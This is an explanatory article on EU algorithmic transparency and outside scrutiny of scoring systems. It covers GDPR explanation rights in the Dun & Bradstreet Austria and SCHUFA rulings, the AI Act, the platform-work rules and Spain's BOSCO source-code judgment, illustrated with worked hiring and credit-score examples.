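# Algorithmic transparency obligations and outside scrutiny of AI systems in the European Union

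## What disclosure and access are for, and how they differ from an audit

Algorithmic transparency obligations are legal duties to reveal information about software that scores, ranks or sorts people, or selects what they see online. Banks use such software to grade borrowers, welfare offices to choose which files to check for fraud, employers to sift applications, and social networks to order posts. In the European Union, most of these duties come from three laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and search engines, and the AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. National laws on public records and court procedure add further duties.

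The usual reason for disclosure and access duties is accountability. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) starts from the premise that nobody can regulate an organisation, or hold it to account, without knowing what it does. It treats transparency as a tool for that purpose, with drawbacks as well as uses.

Disclosure is information about a system that its owner must publish or hand over, in a form the owner prepares. Access is the ability to inspect or test the system, its code, its data or its records directly. Scrutiny is any outside examination, whether by a person affected, a journalist, a researcher, a court or a regulator. An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria that ends in a reported finding.

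Audits also differ in who carries them out. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls an audit first-party when the developer's own organisation does the work and second-party when the developer pays a contractor to do it. Third-party auditors, such as researchers, journalists or regulators, have no contract with the developer.

### One hiring program, examined five ways

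Suppose a warehouse company gets 9,000 job applications a year and buys a program that scores every CV from 0 to 100. Recruiters read only the CVs that score 70 or more. A woman with ten years of experience applies one evening and receives a rejection the next morning.

A job applicant who isn't told that a program scored her CV will probably assume that a recruiter read it. Once she knows about the program, she can ask about it and knows whom to ask, and a journalist or labour inspector has a reason to investigate, but she still doesn't know whether the program works well.

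Now suppose the software firm that sells the program has to publish its documentation, which is a form of disclosure. She learns that the program compares each CV with those of people the company hired over the past eight years, that it ignores names and photographs, and that its choices matched the recruiters' own in 84 percent of trial cases. A careful reader can suspect from this that the program will copy past prejudice along with past hiring. But the firm picked the measures and wrote the text, so a reader who has nothing else must take the 84 percent on trust.

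A researcher with black-box access can only send inputs to the program and see its outputs. She takes 500 realistic CVs, makes a copy of each with a thirteen-month gap in employment, and submits both versions. The copies score eleven points lower on average. Because the gap is the only difference between the versions, it must be what lowers the score. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces this kind of audit to tests for racial discrimination in housing that United States government economists developed in the 1970s. In later studies, researchers sent employers equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha.

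The researcher cannot learn this way why the gap matters or which untested details also affect the score. For that she needs white-box access, the ability to inspect the program's code, intermediate calculations and weights (the numbers set in training that determine each score). She finds that the program counts the months an applicant worked in the past three years and has no rule about gaps. It therefore also marks down people who were ill or have just finished a degree, which she had not tested for. She can now tell the firm what to change.

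An eleven-point difference is only a measurement. It becomes an audit finding when someone compares it with a criterion, such as a rule that parental leave must not reduce an applicant's chances, and reports that the program breaks the rule. Two people who agree on the measurement can reach different verdicts if they apply different criteria.

An audit also requires that records exist. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, use "auditability" for the conditions that make an independent check possible, such as documentation, traceable data and logs, whether or not the system is easy to understand. If the company deletes its scores every Friday, nobody can establish how last month's applicants fared, even with full access to the model.

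### Who gets to see what

A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against her and how to correct a mistake. An average over 9,000 applicants does little to help her, but a researcher who studies discrimination needs such averages. Regulators need enough detail to prove a breach. The general public mostly needs to know that the program exists, what it is for and whether anyone competent has checked it. A transparency duty can also cover only some aspects of a system. The European Parliamentary Research Service lists seven: the data, the algorithms, the goals and their order of priority, the outcomes, compliance with the rules, any deliberate influence on the results, and the use of personal data.

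Disclosures to a wide audience usually contain less detail. If the software firm published its training data, it would expose the CVs of former applicants, and a skilled attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from a published model. The code may also contain a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that its holder keeps secret and the law protects. Owners also warn that people will game a system once they know how it works, but this concern is only sometimes justified. Some applicants who learn that the program rewards a forklift licence will get one, which benefits the employer. If applicants could raise their scores just by adding the word "dynamic" to their CVs, the program was already bad and secrecy was protecting it.

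Qualified transparency is the common compromise. An authority or a vetted expert receives full information in confidence, while the public gets a summary or nothing. Sandvig and colleagues discuss the law professor Frank Pasquale's 2010 proposal that expert third parties hold algorithms in escrow. The European Parliamentary Research Service suggests a similar arrangement, in which independent data scientists examine training data in private and publish their conclusions. The experts see far more than the public could, but readers of the summary cannot repeat their work. A duty of confidence may also stop the experts from telling another regulator or a newspaper what they have seen.

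### Secrecy, skill and scale

How much any of these people gain depends on what makes the system opaque. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) summarises three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016: organisations keep systems secret, most people lack the technical skill to understand them, and machine-learning models are opaque in themselves because of their scale and the way they work.

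Disclosure can remove secrecy if the law requires it and an authority is willing to enforce it. A job applicant who cannot read code will not be helped by seeing it, but the law can have the code sent to someone who can read it. Neither step does much to reduce the opacity of machine learning. An expert with access to every weight of a large model has millions or billions of numbers, few if any of which correspond to a reason that a person would recognise. Deeper access is still useful, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than black-box access.

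Experts can also fail to understand ordinary software from its code. The discussion site Reddit published most of its ranking code, and Sandvig and colleagues describe how programmers then argued in public about what one part of it did. An important tactic was to run the code on data and examine the results. This helps because discrimination can rarely be traced to a single line of code. The same formula may do no harm with one set of applicants and considerable harm with another, so an auditor who has the code but not the data may find nothing.

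### Audits without the owner's help

Outsiders can sometimes find bias in a system before its workings are disclosed. This counts against the many arguments for disclosure that treat it as necessary, even if insufficient, for examining a system. In an early case, American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights with many airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and the discovery led the US Civil Aeronautics Board in 1984 to require reservation systems to give anyone who asked the criteria for ranking flights and the weight of each.

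In a 2014 paper, Sandvig and colleagues describe four ways to study an online platform without its code. Researchers can survey users about what the platform showed them, or collect their results. They can scrape the platform with a script that sends repeated requests and saves the answers. They can use sock puppets, which are false accounts controlled by a program. Or they can recruit real people to carry out set tasks. Surveys and scraping give weak evidence about causes. If poorer users get worse search results, for example, the algorithm is only one possible reason. With sock puppets or recruited testers, a researcher can vary one trait and keep the others the same. Sandvig and colleagues favour recruited testers, partly because they expected scraping and false accounts to breach platforms' terms of service and perhaps US computer-crime law.

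The best-known outside audit concerns COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida. They kept the pretrial scores and matched them with later criminal records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

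Northpointe defended the scores with other measures, and *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) recounts the debate about definitions of fairness that followed. ProPublica's own counts show how both sides had a case. Of the black defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent went on to reoffend; of the white defendants, 59 percent. By that measure the score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. The conflict is arithmetical. Let *r* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders whom the score flagged. The share of non-reoffenders whom the score wrongly flags is then

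*r* / (1 − *r*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *s*.

If a system's flags are correct equally often in two groups, and it catches the same share of true cases in each, but true cases are more common in one group, then the rate of wrongful flags must also differ, unless the predictions are perfect. Disclosure does not settle which of these measures a court should care about.

Disclosure would have helped explain how the racial disparity in the scores arose. ProPublica reported that Northpointe explained the basics of its formula but withheld the calculations as proprietary. Race is not among the 137 questions behind the scores, so the disparity must come from other answers, and the journalists could not see which. They had less than black-box access, because they could study the scores that real people had received but could not submit invented answers and change one at a time. Instead, they used statistics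 and found that, after adjusting for prior crimes, age, sex and later reoffending, black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That is weaker evidence than a pair of matched CVs, because the groups may differ in ways the records do not capture.

ProPublica didn't need the vendor's help, but it needed a public body that held the scores and a state with strong open-records laws. Some transparency is therefore still a precondition. Outsiders must know that a system exists, and they need either a way to query it or a record of what it did. Anyone can query a search engine or social network. The warehouse company's program is much harder to test, since a researcher who sent in invented applications would see invitations and rejections but not scores.

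### Explanations, and what follows from seeing

Many proposals would give people an explanation instead of the code or data. Legal scholars of public accountability object that this lets the owner decide what others see. They distinguish disclosure, in which an outsider examines the document or model itself, from communication, in which the party keeping it secret gives its own account of it.

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that approximates the model after the fact, and two methods can identify different factors for the same decision. The software firm could truthfully tell the rejected applicant that two more years of forklift work would have lifted her score above 70, but leave out that a shorter career break would have done the same. She would then have no reason to suspect discrimination.

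Defenders of explanation correctly point out that a layperson can do nothing with raw code. Critics answer that journalists, researchers and courts can use it on the layperson's behalf. The critics' case is strongest where nobody outside the firm can compare the explanation with the model. A firm will find it much harder to give a misleading explanation if a regulator or a court's expert can make that comparison.

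Ananny and Crawford doubt that even seeing a system directly is enough. *Seeing without knowing* (2018) sets out ten limits of the transparency ideal. An owner can bury the one important page among thousands of others. A copy of the code goes out of date when the system changes. Exposure does little to a company that can withstand bad publicity, and Ananny and Crawford give data brokers, firms that trade in personal information, as an example. They want investigators to examine the whole system of people, institutions and software. In the hiring case, the warehouse company chose the cut-off of 70, and inspecting the model would not reveal that choice.

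The article explains why the recipient matters so much, but it is a conceptual argument and does not measure how often disclosure fails. *Transparent to whom?*, by Kemper and Kolkman, similarly concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. EU law gives each audience something different, and Hartmann and colleagues regard the AI Act's lack of data access for researchers and civil society as a serious gap.

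| Law | Person affected | Public and researchers | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Information about the logic of fully automated decisions with significant effects | No specific right | Any information that data protection authorities need for their work |
| DSA | Reasons when a platform removes their content | Advertising archives and reports for everyone; unpublished data for researchers whom a national authority has approved | Data, explanations of algorithms and inspections |
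| AI Act | An explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions | A public register of high-risk systems; no data access for researchers | Technical documentation, training data and, under conditions, source code |

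## A refused phone contract: the right to an explanation of a credit score

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on how much the GDPR obliges a company to reveal about the logic of an automated decision. The question had been disputed until then, and the case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer identified only as CK. A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend her contract because an automated credit check had rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode, carried out the check. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The agency challenged the order in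 the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more than it already had.

The agency had sent CK a score that showed very good credit standing, and had explained that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Neither the score nor the explanation accounted for the refusal. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, and the court's decision became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna, the enforcing authority, to make the agency comply. The city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had given her no new information since the court's decision.

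CK challenged the city's refusal in the Administrative Court of Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert said this included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court thought that only this information would allow anyone to verify the agency's account, and it saw clear signs that the account was false. In February 2022 it asked the CJEU how much of this information the GDPR requires the agency to disclose.

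### When a score counts as a decision

The answer depends on two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

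Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person to the information for doing so. On request, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data) must tell her whether it makes such decisions about her, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the processing is likely to mean for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without a request.

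A credit agency could try to avoid these duties by arguing that it only calculates scores and that somebody else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made this argument after a lender turned down a woman known in the proceedings as OQ. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The Vienna case was on hold while the CJEU dealt with OQ's case.

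In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU rejected the credit agency's argument and held that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay a loan. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score itself therefore had a significant effect. If a lender draws strongly on a score, calculating it counts as an automated decision, and the agency must provide the explanation.

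Under the opposite reading, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not have explained the score, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates it.

Whether the ruling applies depends on how heavily a lender relies on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, pointed out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding by the German court. A lender that often overrules the score could argue that its own staff decide, and the CJEU gave no percentage at which strong reliance begins. But a lender probably can't escape the rule by having an employee sign every refusal if the employee nearly always follows the score.

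### What the agency must explain

In CK's case, the CJEU found that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation". The language versions of the GDPR differ on whether the information has to be useful, relevant, important or easy to understand, and the court treated these meanings as complementary. It also reasoned that the customer needs the information because she cannot sensibly contest a decision, or give her side of it, before she understands the reasons.

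The agency must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. This mattered to CK because the account she had received did not fit the refusal. If the operator received a worse profile than the one she saw, she is entitled to see it. The agency must also explain how it reached the worse result and why that result differs from the one it reported to her.

The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must enable the customer to understand which of her personal data the agency used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this duty, since most customers could not follow either. The agency does not have to disclose the full algorithm, but it cannot use the complexity of the calculation as an excuse.

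The CJEU suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough to explain a credit profile. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The court left the Vienna judges to decide whether one would be enough in CK's case.

An agency that considers some of the information a trade secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, cannot decide for itself to withhold it. It must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. This is a form of qualified transparency, and the authority's staff have a duty of secrecy. National law cannot fix the outcome in advance, because the interests must be weighed case by case. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out a provision like Austria's, which as a rule denied people access to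 their data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret.

The court did not adopt the expert's list. CK can check whether the agency holds correct data about her, because the general right of access covers that, but the judgment gives her no direct way to check whether the explanation is true. The list of other customers' scores might have let her do so, but because it contains other people's data, it would go to an authority or court first. If neither examines a customer's case, the customer has to trust the agency's account.

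The Vienna court still had to apply the judgment to CK's dispute, more than five years after the decision CK was trying to enforce.

### A score with three factors

An invented example shows what such an explanation can achieve. A credit agency rates each applicant from 0 to 100 on three factors, multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. A phone operator refuses anyone who scores below 60. One applicant has these ratings:

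| Factor | Weight | Her rating | Contribution to the score | Rating that would have brought her to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 92 |
| Time at current address | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | 40 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 70 |

Her score is 40 + 6 + 8 = 54, six points short. The last column assumes that only one factor changes. To add six points, that factor's rating must rise by 6 divided by its weight, which means a rise of 12 for her payment record, 20 for time at her address and 30 for her neighbourhood.

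The agency gives a rating of 20 to people who have lived at their address for less than two years and 40 to those who have lived there for two to five years. It could therefore explain the refusal by telling her that if she had lived at her address for at least two years, she would have scored 60 and the operator would have accepted her.

This helps her more than the formula would. She could not tell from the weights alone what had counted against her, because she would not know her ratings or the two-year boundary. The sentence is also exact, unlike many post-hoc explanations, because the agency can test it by rerunning the real calculation with a different input.

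She can now check the facts. If the agency's file wrongly shows her at the address for fourteen months instead of twenty-six, she can have the date corrected, which raises her score to 60. If the date is right, she can ask for a person to review the refusal. She can then explain that she moved for a new job and argue that a recent move is a poor reason to doubt that she will pay €10 a month.

Like the applicant to the warehouse company, she may still miss a better objection, which is that her neighbourhood may be a proxy for ethnic origin. A higher rating for the neighbourhood would also have reversed the refusal. The agency has to make clear that it used her address, but it may be able to leave out how many points she lost because of it.

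An explanation of her own refusal also cannot show how often the score is wrong about other people. Suppose 1,000 customers born in the country and 1,000 born abroad would all pay every bill, but their scores lead the phone company to refuse 50 of the first group and 200 of the second, because recent arrivals have had less time to settle at one address. All 250 could receive the same truthful sentence about the two-year boundary without learning that the error rate is four times as high for people born abroad.

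To find that out, someone would need scores, countries of birth and payment records for many customers. ProPublica had comparable records for COMPAS. Even the agency would struggle to measure the difference fully, because it often cannot know whether a refused customer would have paid.

### Explanations under the AI Act and in platform work

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out. It applies when a deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system, bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so a bank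 cannot avoid this duty by showing that an employee made the final choice.

In other ways the right is narrower. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and only to AI systems. A three-factor score with weights set by hand might not count as an AI system, whereas the GDPR covers automated decisions whatever the technique.

It is also unclear when people will be able to use Article 86. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in May that the two institutions had agreed a new timetable for the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the postponed deadlines have been in force since July. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the rules that define high-risk systems, but a customer may be unable to rely on it until those rules apply.

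The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives stronger rights to people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number at about 43 million in the EU. The directive regulates algorithmic management, in which software assigns work or helps make decisions about workers. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists rights to be informed about the automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect working conditions.

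Workers have these rights even when the software only supports a human decision. Platforms must disclose the main parameters of their systems and the relative importance of each, and workers' representatives also receive information. At least every two years, platforms must involve these representatives in evaluating how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. A union can therefore learn about patterns that an explanation given to one courier would not show.

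Most of these workers do not have the new rights yet. Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia among the states that had adopted the necessary laws. In states that have not, couriers still depend on the GDPR and existing national rules, because a directive generally imposes no duties on private companies until national law does.

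### The proposal to amend the GDPR

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, dropped that change in their first draft, as EDRi noted with approval in *The Digital Omnibus*. Their second draft, from April 2026, kept the prohibition but clarified the exception for contracts, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for the negotiators. Under this draft, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. This would matter to a phone operator, because an employee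 can usually check a customer's credit by hand.

The negotiating position that the governments agreed on 21 October 2026 would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, although KIberblick notes that the Council's press release left open how much easier. Critics worry about such limits because people use access requests for more than checking their address. Turki (2026), in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

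None of this is law yet. Negotiations between the governments and the European Parliament can begin only when the Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, rejects any compromise on data protection, while the other, Aura Salla, wants real deregulation. They also have more than 1,500 amendments from other members to work through.

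### Do individual explanations help oversight?

Sceptics doubt that explanations to individuals do much to constrain a scoring system. A system's worst faults often lie in how it treats whole groups, but an explanation covers only one person. The agency also writes the explanation, and the customer can rarely verify it. Few people will go to court over €10 a month, and those who do may face the same obstacles as CK. The authority issued an order and a court made a final decision in her favour, but the city would not enforce it, and a lawsuit against the city went to the CJEU. The right can also leave customers to do work that a regulator should do.

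Defenders can point to the same case, in which CK's request revealed that the agency's account contradicted the refusal. An outsider without her documents could hardly have noticed this. Her lawsuit also produced an EU-wide ruling and defeated an Austrian rule that had generally shielded trade secrets. Customers and workers can also act together. According to Turki's article, Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their employment rights.

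If 400 refused customers compared their explanations and found that 300 mentioned a recent move, a journalist or regulator would know which factor to examine first. But the customers could not calculate error rates for different groups, because they would have no data on the people the operator accepted and no record of who would have paid.

The sceptics are right that even a perfect explanation of one refusal would leave this gap. That is a good reason to give someone else access to the wider data, but not to deny customers an explanation, since one customer's complaint can alert an authority to a faulty system. Data protection authorities can already demand such data when they need it, including the scores and payment records of thousands of customers. In CK's case, the authority's order concerned only the information the agency owed her.

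## BOSCO: the source code of Spain's electricity subsidy program

CK won the right to an explanation of her own credit check, but not access to the agency's algorithm. Later in 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the state to give BOSCO's source code to an organisation that had never been refused a subsidy itself.

BOSCO checks whether a household qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for people the law classes as vulnerable consumers. The discount is 35 percent, or 50 percent for the severely vulnerable, according to the Tribunal Supremo's judgment, *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025). People apply to their electricity supplier, which enters their details into BOSCO. The program consults official records and reports either whether the applicant meets the requirements or that it could not complete the check. The supplier must follow the result.

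When BOSCO refuses someone, it gives no reasons. This keeps the supplier from learning private facts, such as whether a customer is a victim of gender violence, but the customer has no other way to find out why they were refused.

The criteria are public. A household's income must be below a limit that depends on its size and rises in special circumstances, for example if a member has a disability. Large families and some pensioners qualify whatever their income. Programmers wrote these rules into BOSCO's code. Unlike the models that Dutch authorities used to look for welfare fraud, BOSCO does not learn from data, so each condition in its code should match a published provision.

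### What the foundation asked for and what it got

Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors Spanish public institutions, asked for BOSCO's source code in September 2018. It knew the eligibility rules well because it had worked that year with the market regulator CNMC on an online tool that lets people check whether they qualify for the subsidy, according to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code*.

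Civio based its request on Spain's 2013 transparency law, which lets anyone ask public bodies for information they hold without giving a reason. It asked for the technical specification, the test results, the source code of the version in use, and any other document that would show how BOSCO works. Source code is the text of a program as programmers write it, before a computer converts it into a form it can run.

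The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal. Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, the body that reviews such refusals. The ministry then argued, among other things, that a program is not public information because it is neither "content" nor a "document". By the time the case reached the Tribunal Supremo, nobody disputed that the law covers software.

In February 2019 the council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the source code, which it considered protected as intellectual property. Civio received one document describing what the program does and how, and another listing situations an applicant may be in and the result BOSCO should give in each.

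These were enough for Civio to report errors that year. It found that BOSCO refused the discount to widows who were entitled to it. The program also asked large families for a consent that the regulations did not require. A supplier cannot process an application that lacks a required consent, so the extra demand could exclude families who qualify regardless of income.

No court has confirmed these errors. The court of first instance thought the allegation baseless because, in its view, the two documents showed that BOSCO worked correctly. It added that when BOSCO lacks the data for a calculation, the applicant can still supply papers. The Tribunal Supremo recorded the errors as Civio's claims and did not rule on them. Still, Civio used documents written by the ministry to find specific faults, which supports disclosing such documents even when the code is withheld. But Civio could not tell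 from the documents whether the running program matched its description or contained other mistakes.

### A rule in five lines

Suppose a regulation sets an income limit of €12,000 a year. The limit rises to €16,000 if someone in the household has a disability, is a victim of gender violence or of terrorism, or is a single parent. Large families and people on the minimum pension qualify at any income. A programmer turns this into five lines, and the computer stops at the first line that gives an answer:

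```
1  limit = 12,000
2  if disability or gender violence or single parent: limit = 16,000
3  if income is not above limit: ELIGIBLE
4  if large family or minimum pension: ELIGIBLE
5  otherwise: NOT ELIGIBLE
```

Anyone who compares line 2 with the regulation can see that the line omits victims of terrorism. Without any data about applicants, they can also work out that the mistake harms exactly those households that include a victim of terrorism, earn between €12,000 and €16,000, and do not qualify in some other way.

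A tester with black-box access could easily miss that the program ignores whether an applicant is a victim of terrorism. The program would correctly accept a fictional victim who earns €9,000 and correctly refuse him if she raised his income to €20,000.

Testing the program on real cases may also miss the error. If the program wrongly refuses one application in 5,000, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of those applications is (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000, or about 82 percent. Over 1.5 million applications, it would wrongly refuse 300 households.

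A careful tester would catch this error by writing one case for every category in the regulation, each with an income just above the basic limit. But the official list of test cases may omit victims of terrorism, since whoever forgot them in the code may have forgotten them in the list too. Testing is even less likely to catch a condition that should not be there at all. If a sixth line refused everyone whose surname had more than twenty letters, nothing in the regulation would prompt anyone to test for it, but someone reading the code would see it.

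The real BOSCO program is no doubt much harder to read than this. Programmers can misread ordinary software, as the argument over Reddit's ranking code showed, and they cannot tell from the code that a tax record is out of date. But a reader who finds a condition that looks wrong can run the code on an invented applicant and compare the result with what the regulation requires.

### The security objection

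Civio lost twice in court before it won. A central administrative court dismissed its case in December 2021, and the National Court (Audiencia Nacional) dismissed its appeal in April 2024. According to Civio, the two courts ordered it to pay €2,000 and €1,500 in costs.

Both courts reasoned that the regulations, not the software, determine whether a refusal is lawful, and that a refused applicant can challenge the decision. This is true of any single refusal, but it is less reassuring when applicants receive no reasons that they could contest and the same mistake affects everyone in the same position.

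The courts also accepted that publishing the code would be dangerous, based mainly on a report by a senior official whose unit runs BOSCO for the ministry. He argued that an attacker could study the code until they found a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw the defenders do not yet know about and so cannot patch. He said the ministry's staff would struggle to notice the attack, giving the attacker time to read or change data on applicants' incomes and disabilities, try to get into other databases, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, or use the ministry's image for phishing and blackmail. A second report, from the National Cryptologic Centre, concluded that revealing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

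Civio answered that the code should not contain the passwords for the tax and social security databases, and that anyone who wants to imitate the ministry can copy the logo from its websites. Civio also pointed out that the government had published the code of Radar Covid, Spain's contact-tracing app, while fighting in court to keep BOSCO's closed. Carme Artigas, then the secretary of state for digitalisation, said publicly that opening the code would not harm data protection or intellectual property.

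The security objection has some basis, since source code can help an attacker and BOSCO is connected to very sensitive records. But the two reports, as the courts summarised them, described what someone might do with an unknown flaw and did not indicate that BOSCO was more exposed than other software. The government also could not easily argue that people would game the program, since the criteria are already in the regulations.

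Civio asked for at least the part of the code that decides who is eligible, which need not include the connections to other databases. Spanish law requires partial access when a ground for secrecy covers only some of the information. The first court refused to consider partial access because Civio had raised it too late, and the state later argued that the security concerns applied to the whole program.

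### How the Supreme Court weighed the two arguments

The transparency law lists twelve interests that can limit access, including public security and intellectual property. The Tribunal Supremo held that a public body cannot refuse a request just by naming one of them. The body must show that the limit is justified and proportionate to what it protects in the particular case. A court then has to weigh the harm disclosure would do to the protected interest against the interest in access, and must interpret the limits narrowly.

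The government won the preliminary point on intellectual property. Civio had argued that BOSCO was in effect a regulation written in computer language, and therefore not covered by copyright because Spanish law excludes official texts. The court treated BOSCO as an ordinary program protected by copyright, a position Civio had accepted by the time of the hearing.

This did not decide the case. Copyright exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and the court found these purposes much weaker where the state had written a program itself, to meet a legal duty, for a public service outside the market. The mere risk that somebody would copy BOSCO could not justify secrecy.

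The court added that the state could reduce this risk with precautions, such as a ban on sharing the code or a duty of confidentiality. Access under those conditions would come close to qualified transparency, but the order contains no such conditions.

The Tribunal Supremo does not review facts, so it could not reopen the finding that disclosing the code carries a security risk. It objected, however, that the lower courts had weighed nothing against that risk. If a risk common to all source code were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain any. The code also contains no personal data about applicants.

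The judges thought that publishing the source code might even improve security, because it gives the authorities a reason to design the program carefully and lets outsiders find flaws early. They treated both this benefit and the harm from publication as possibilities, and had no measurements of either. They favored publication because the government had described the risks only vaguely and those risks concerned one narrow program, whereas an error in that program could repeatedly deny help to poor households. Civio translates the court's term for this repetition as a "multiplier effect".

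The court also connected the code to the state's duty to give reasons for its decisions. BOSCO rejects applications without explanation, so the only reasons are the conditions programmed into it, and an authority that withholds the code also withholds those reasons. In Civio's translation, the judges call explainable programs "an effective guarantee against arbitrariness or discriminatory bias" and describe avoiding opacity as "consubstantial with the democratic rule of law", meaning part of its nature. The rule of law requires a state to follow its own rules, and outsiders could not verify that it had done so here without reading the code. The court gave this point extra weight because no independent authority supervised programs of this kind.

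For the same reason, it held that a description of how BOSCO works was not enough. The CJEU had preferred an explanation to a formula in CK's case, but CK wanted to contest one decision, whereas Civio wanted to check whether the whole program followed the law. The right to an explanation and the right to see the source code can coexist. In 2024 the Spanish data protection authority classified BOSCO's answers as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which should entitle a refused applicant to an explanation of her case.

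### After the judgment

The judgment orders the state to provide the source code, and Civio says in *Towards transparency of automated decisions* that this will allow it to look for further errors. The page's timeline ends with the judgment, and its case files include the program's description and test cases, but no source code or findings based on it. The errors Civio has made public are those it found in 2019, without the code.

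Civio has now turned to a system in Galicia that uses AI to match unemployed people with job offers. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reported in September that the regional government and transparency commission refuse to release the model. They argue that publication would cost the region its "return on investment" and cite unspecified security problems. Civio has taken the dispute to Galicia's high court.

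The security argument looks weak after BOSCO, where the Tribunal Supremo required more than a general warning. The investment argument may need a closer look, because a region that can show it plans to license the system to others would have a commercial interest that the state lacked in BOSCO. The region would still have to explain why that interest outweighs the public's.

### How far the ruling reaches

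Civio says the ruling now applies to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, says it consolidates algorithmic transparency. The court itself was more cautious, saying that transparency may sometimes require access to source code and that interests must be weighed separately for each new request.

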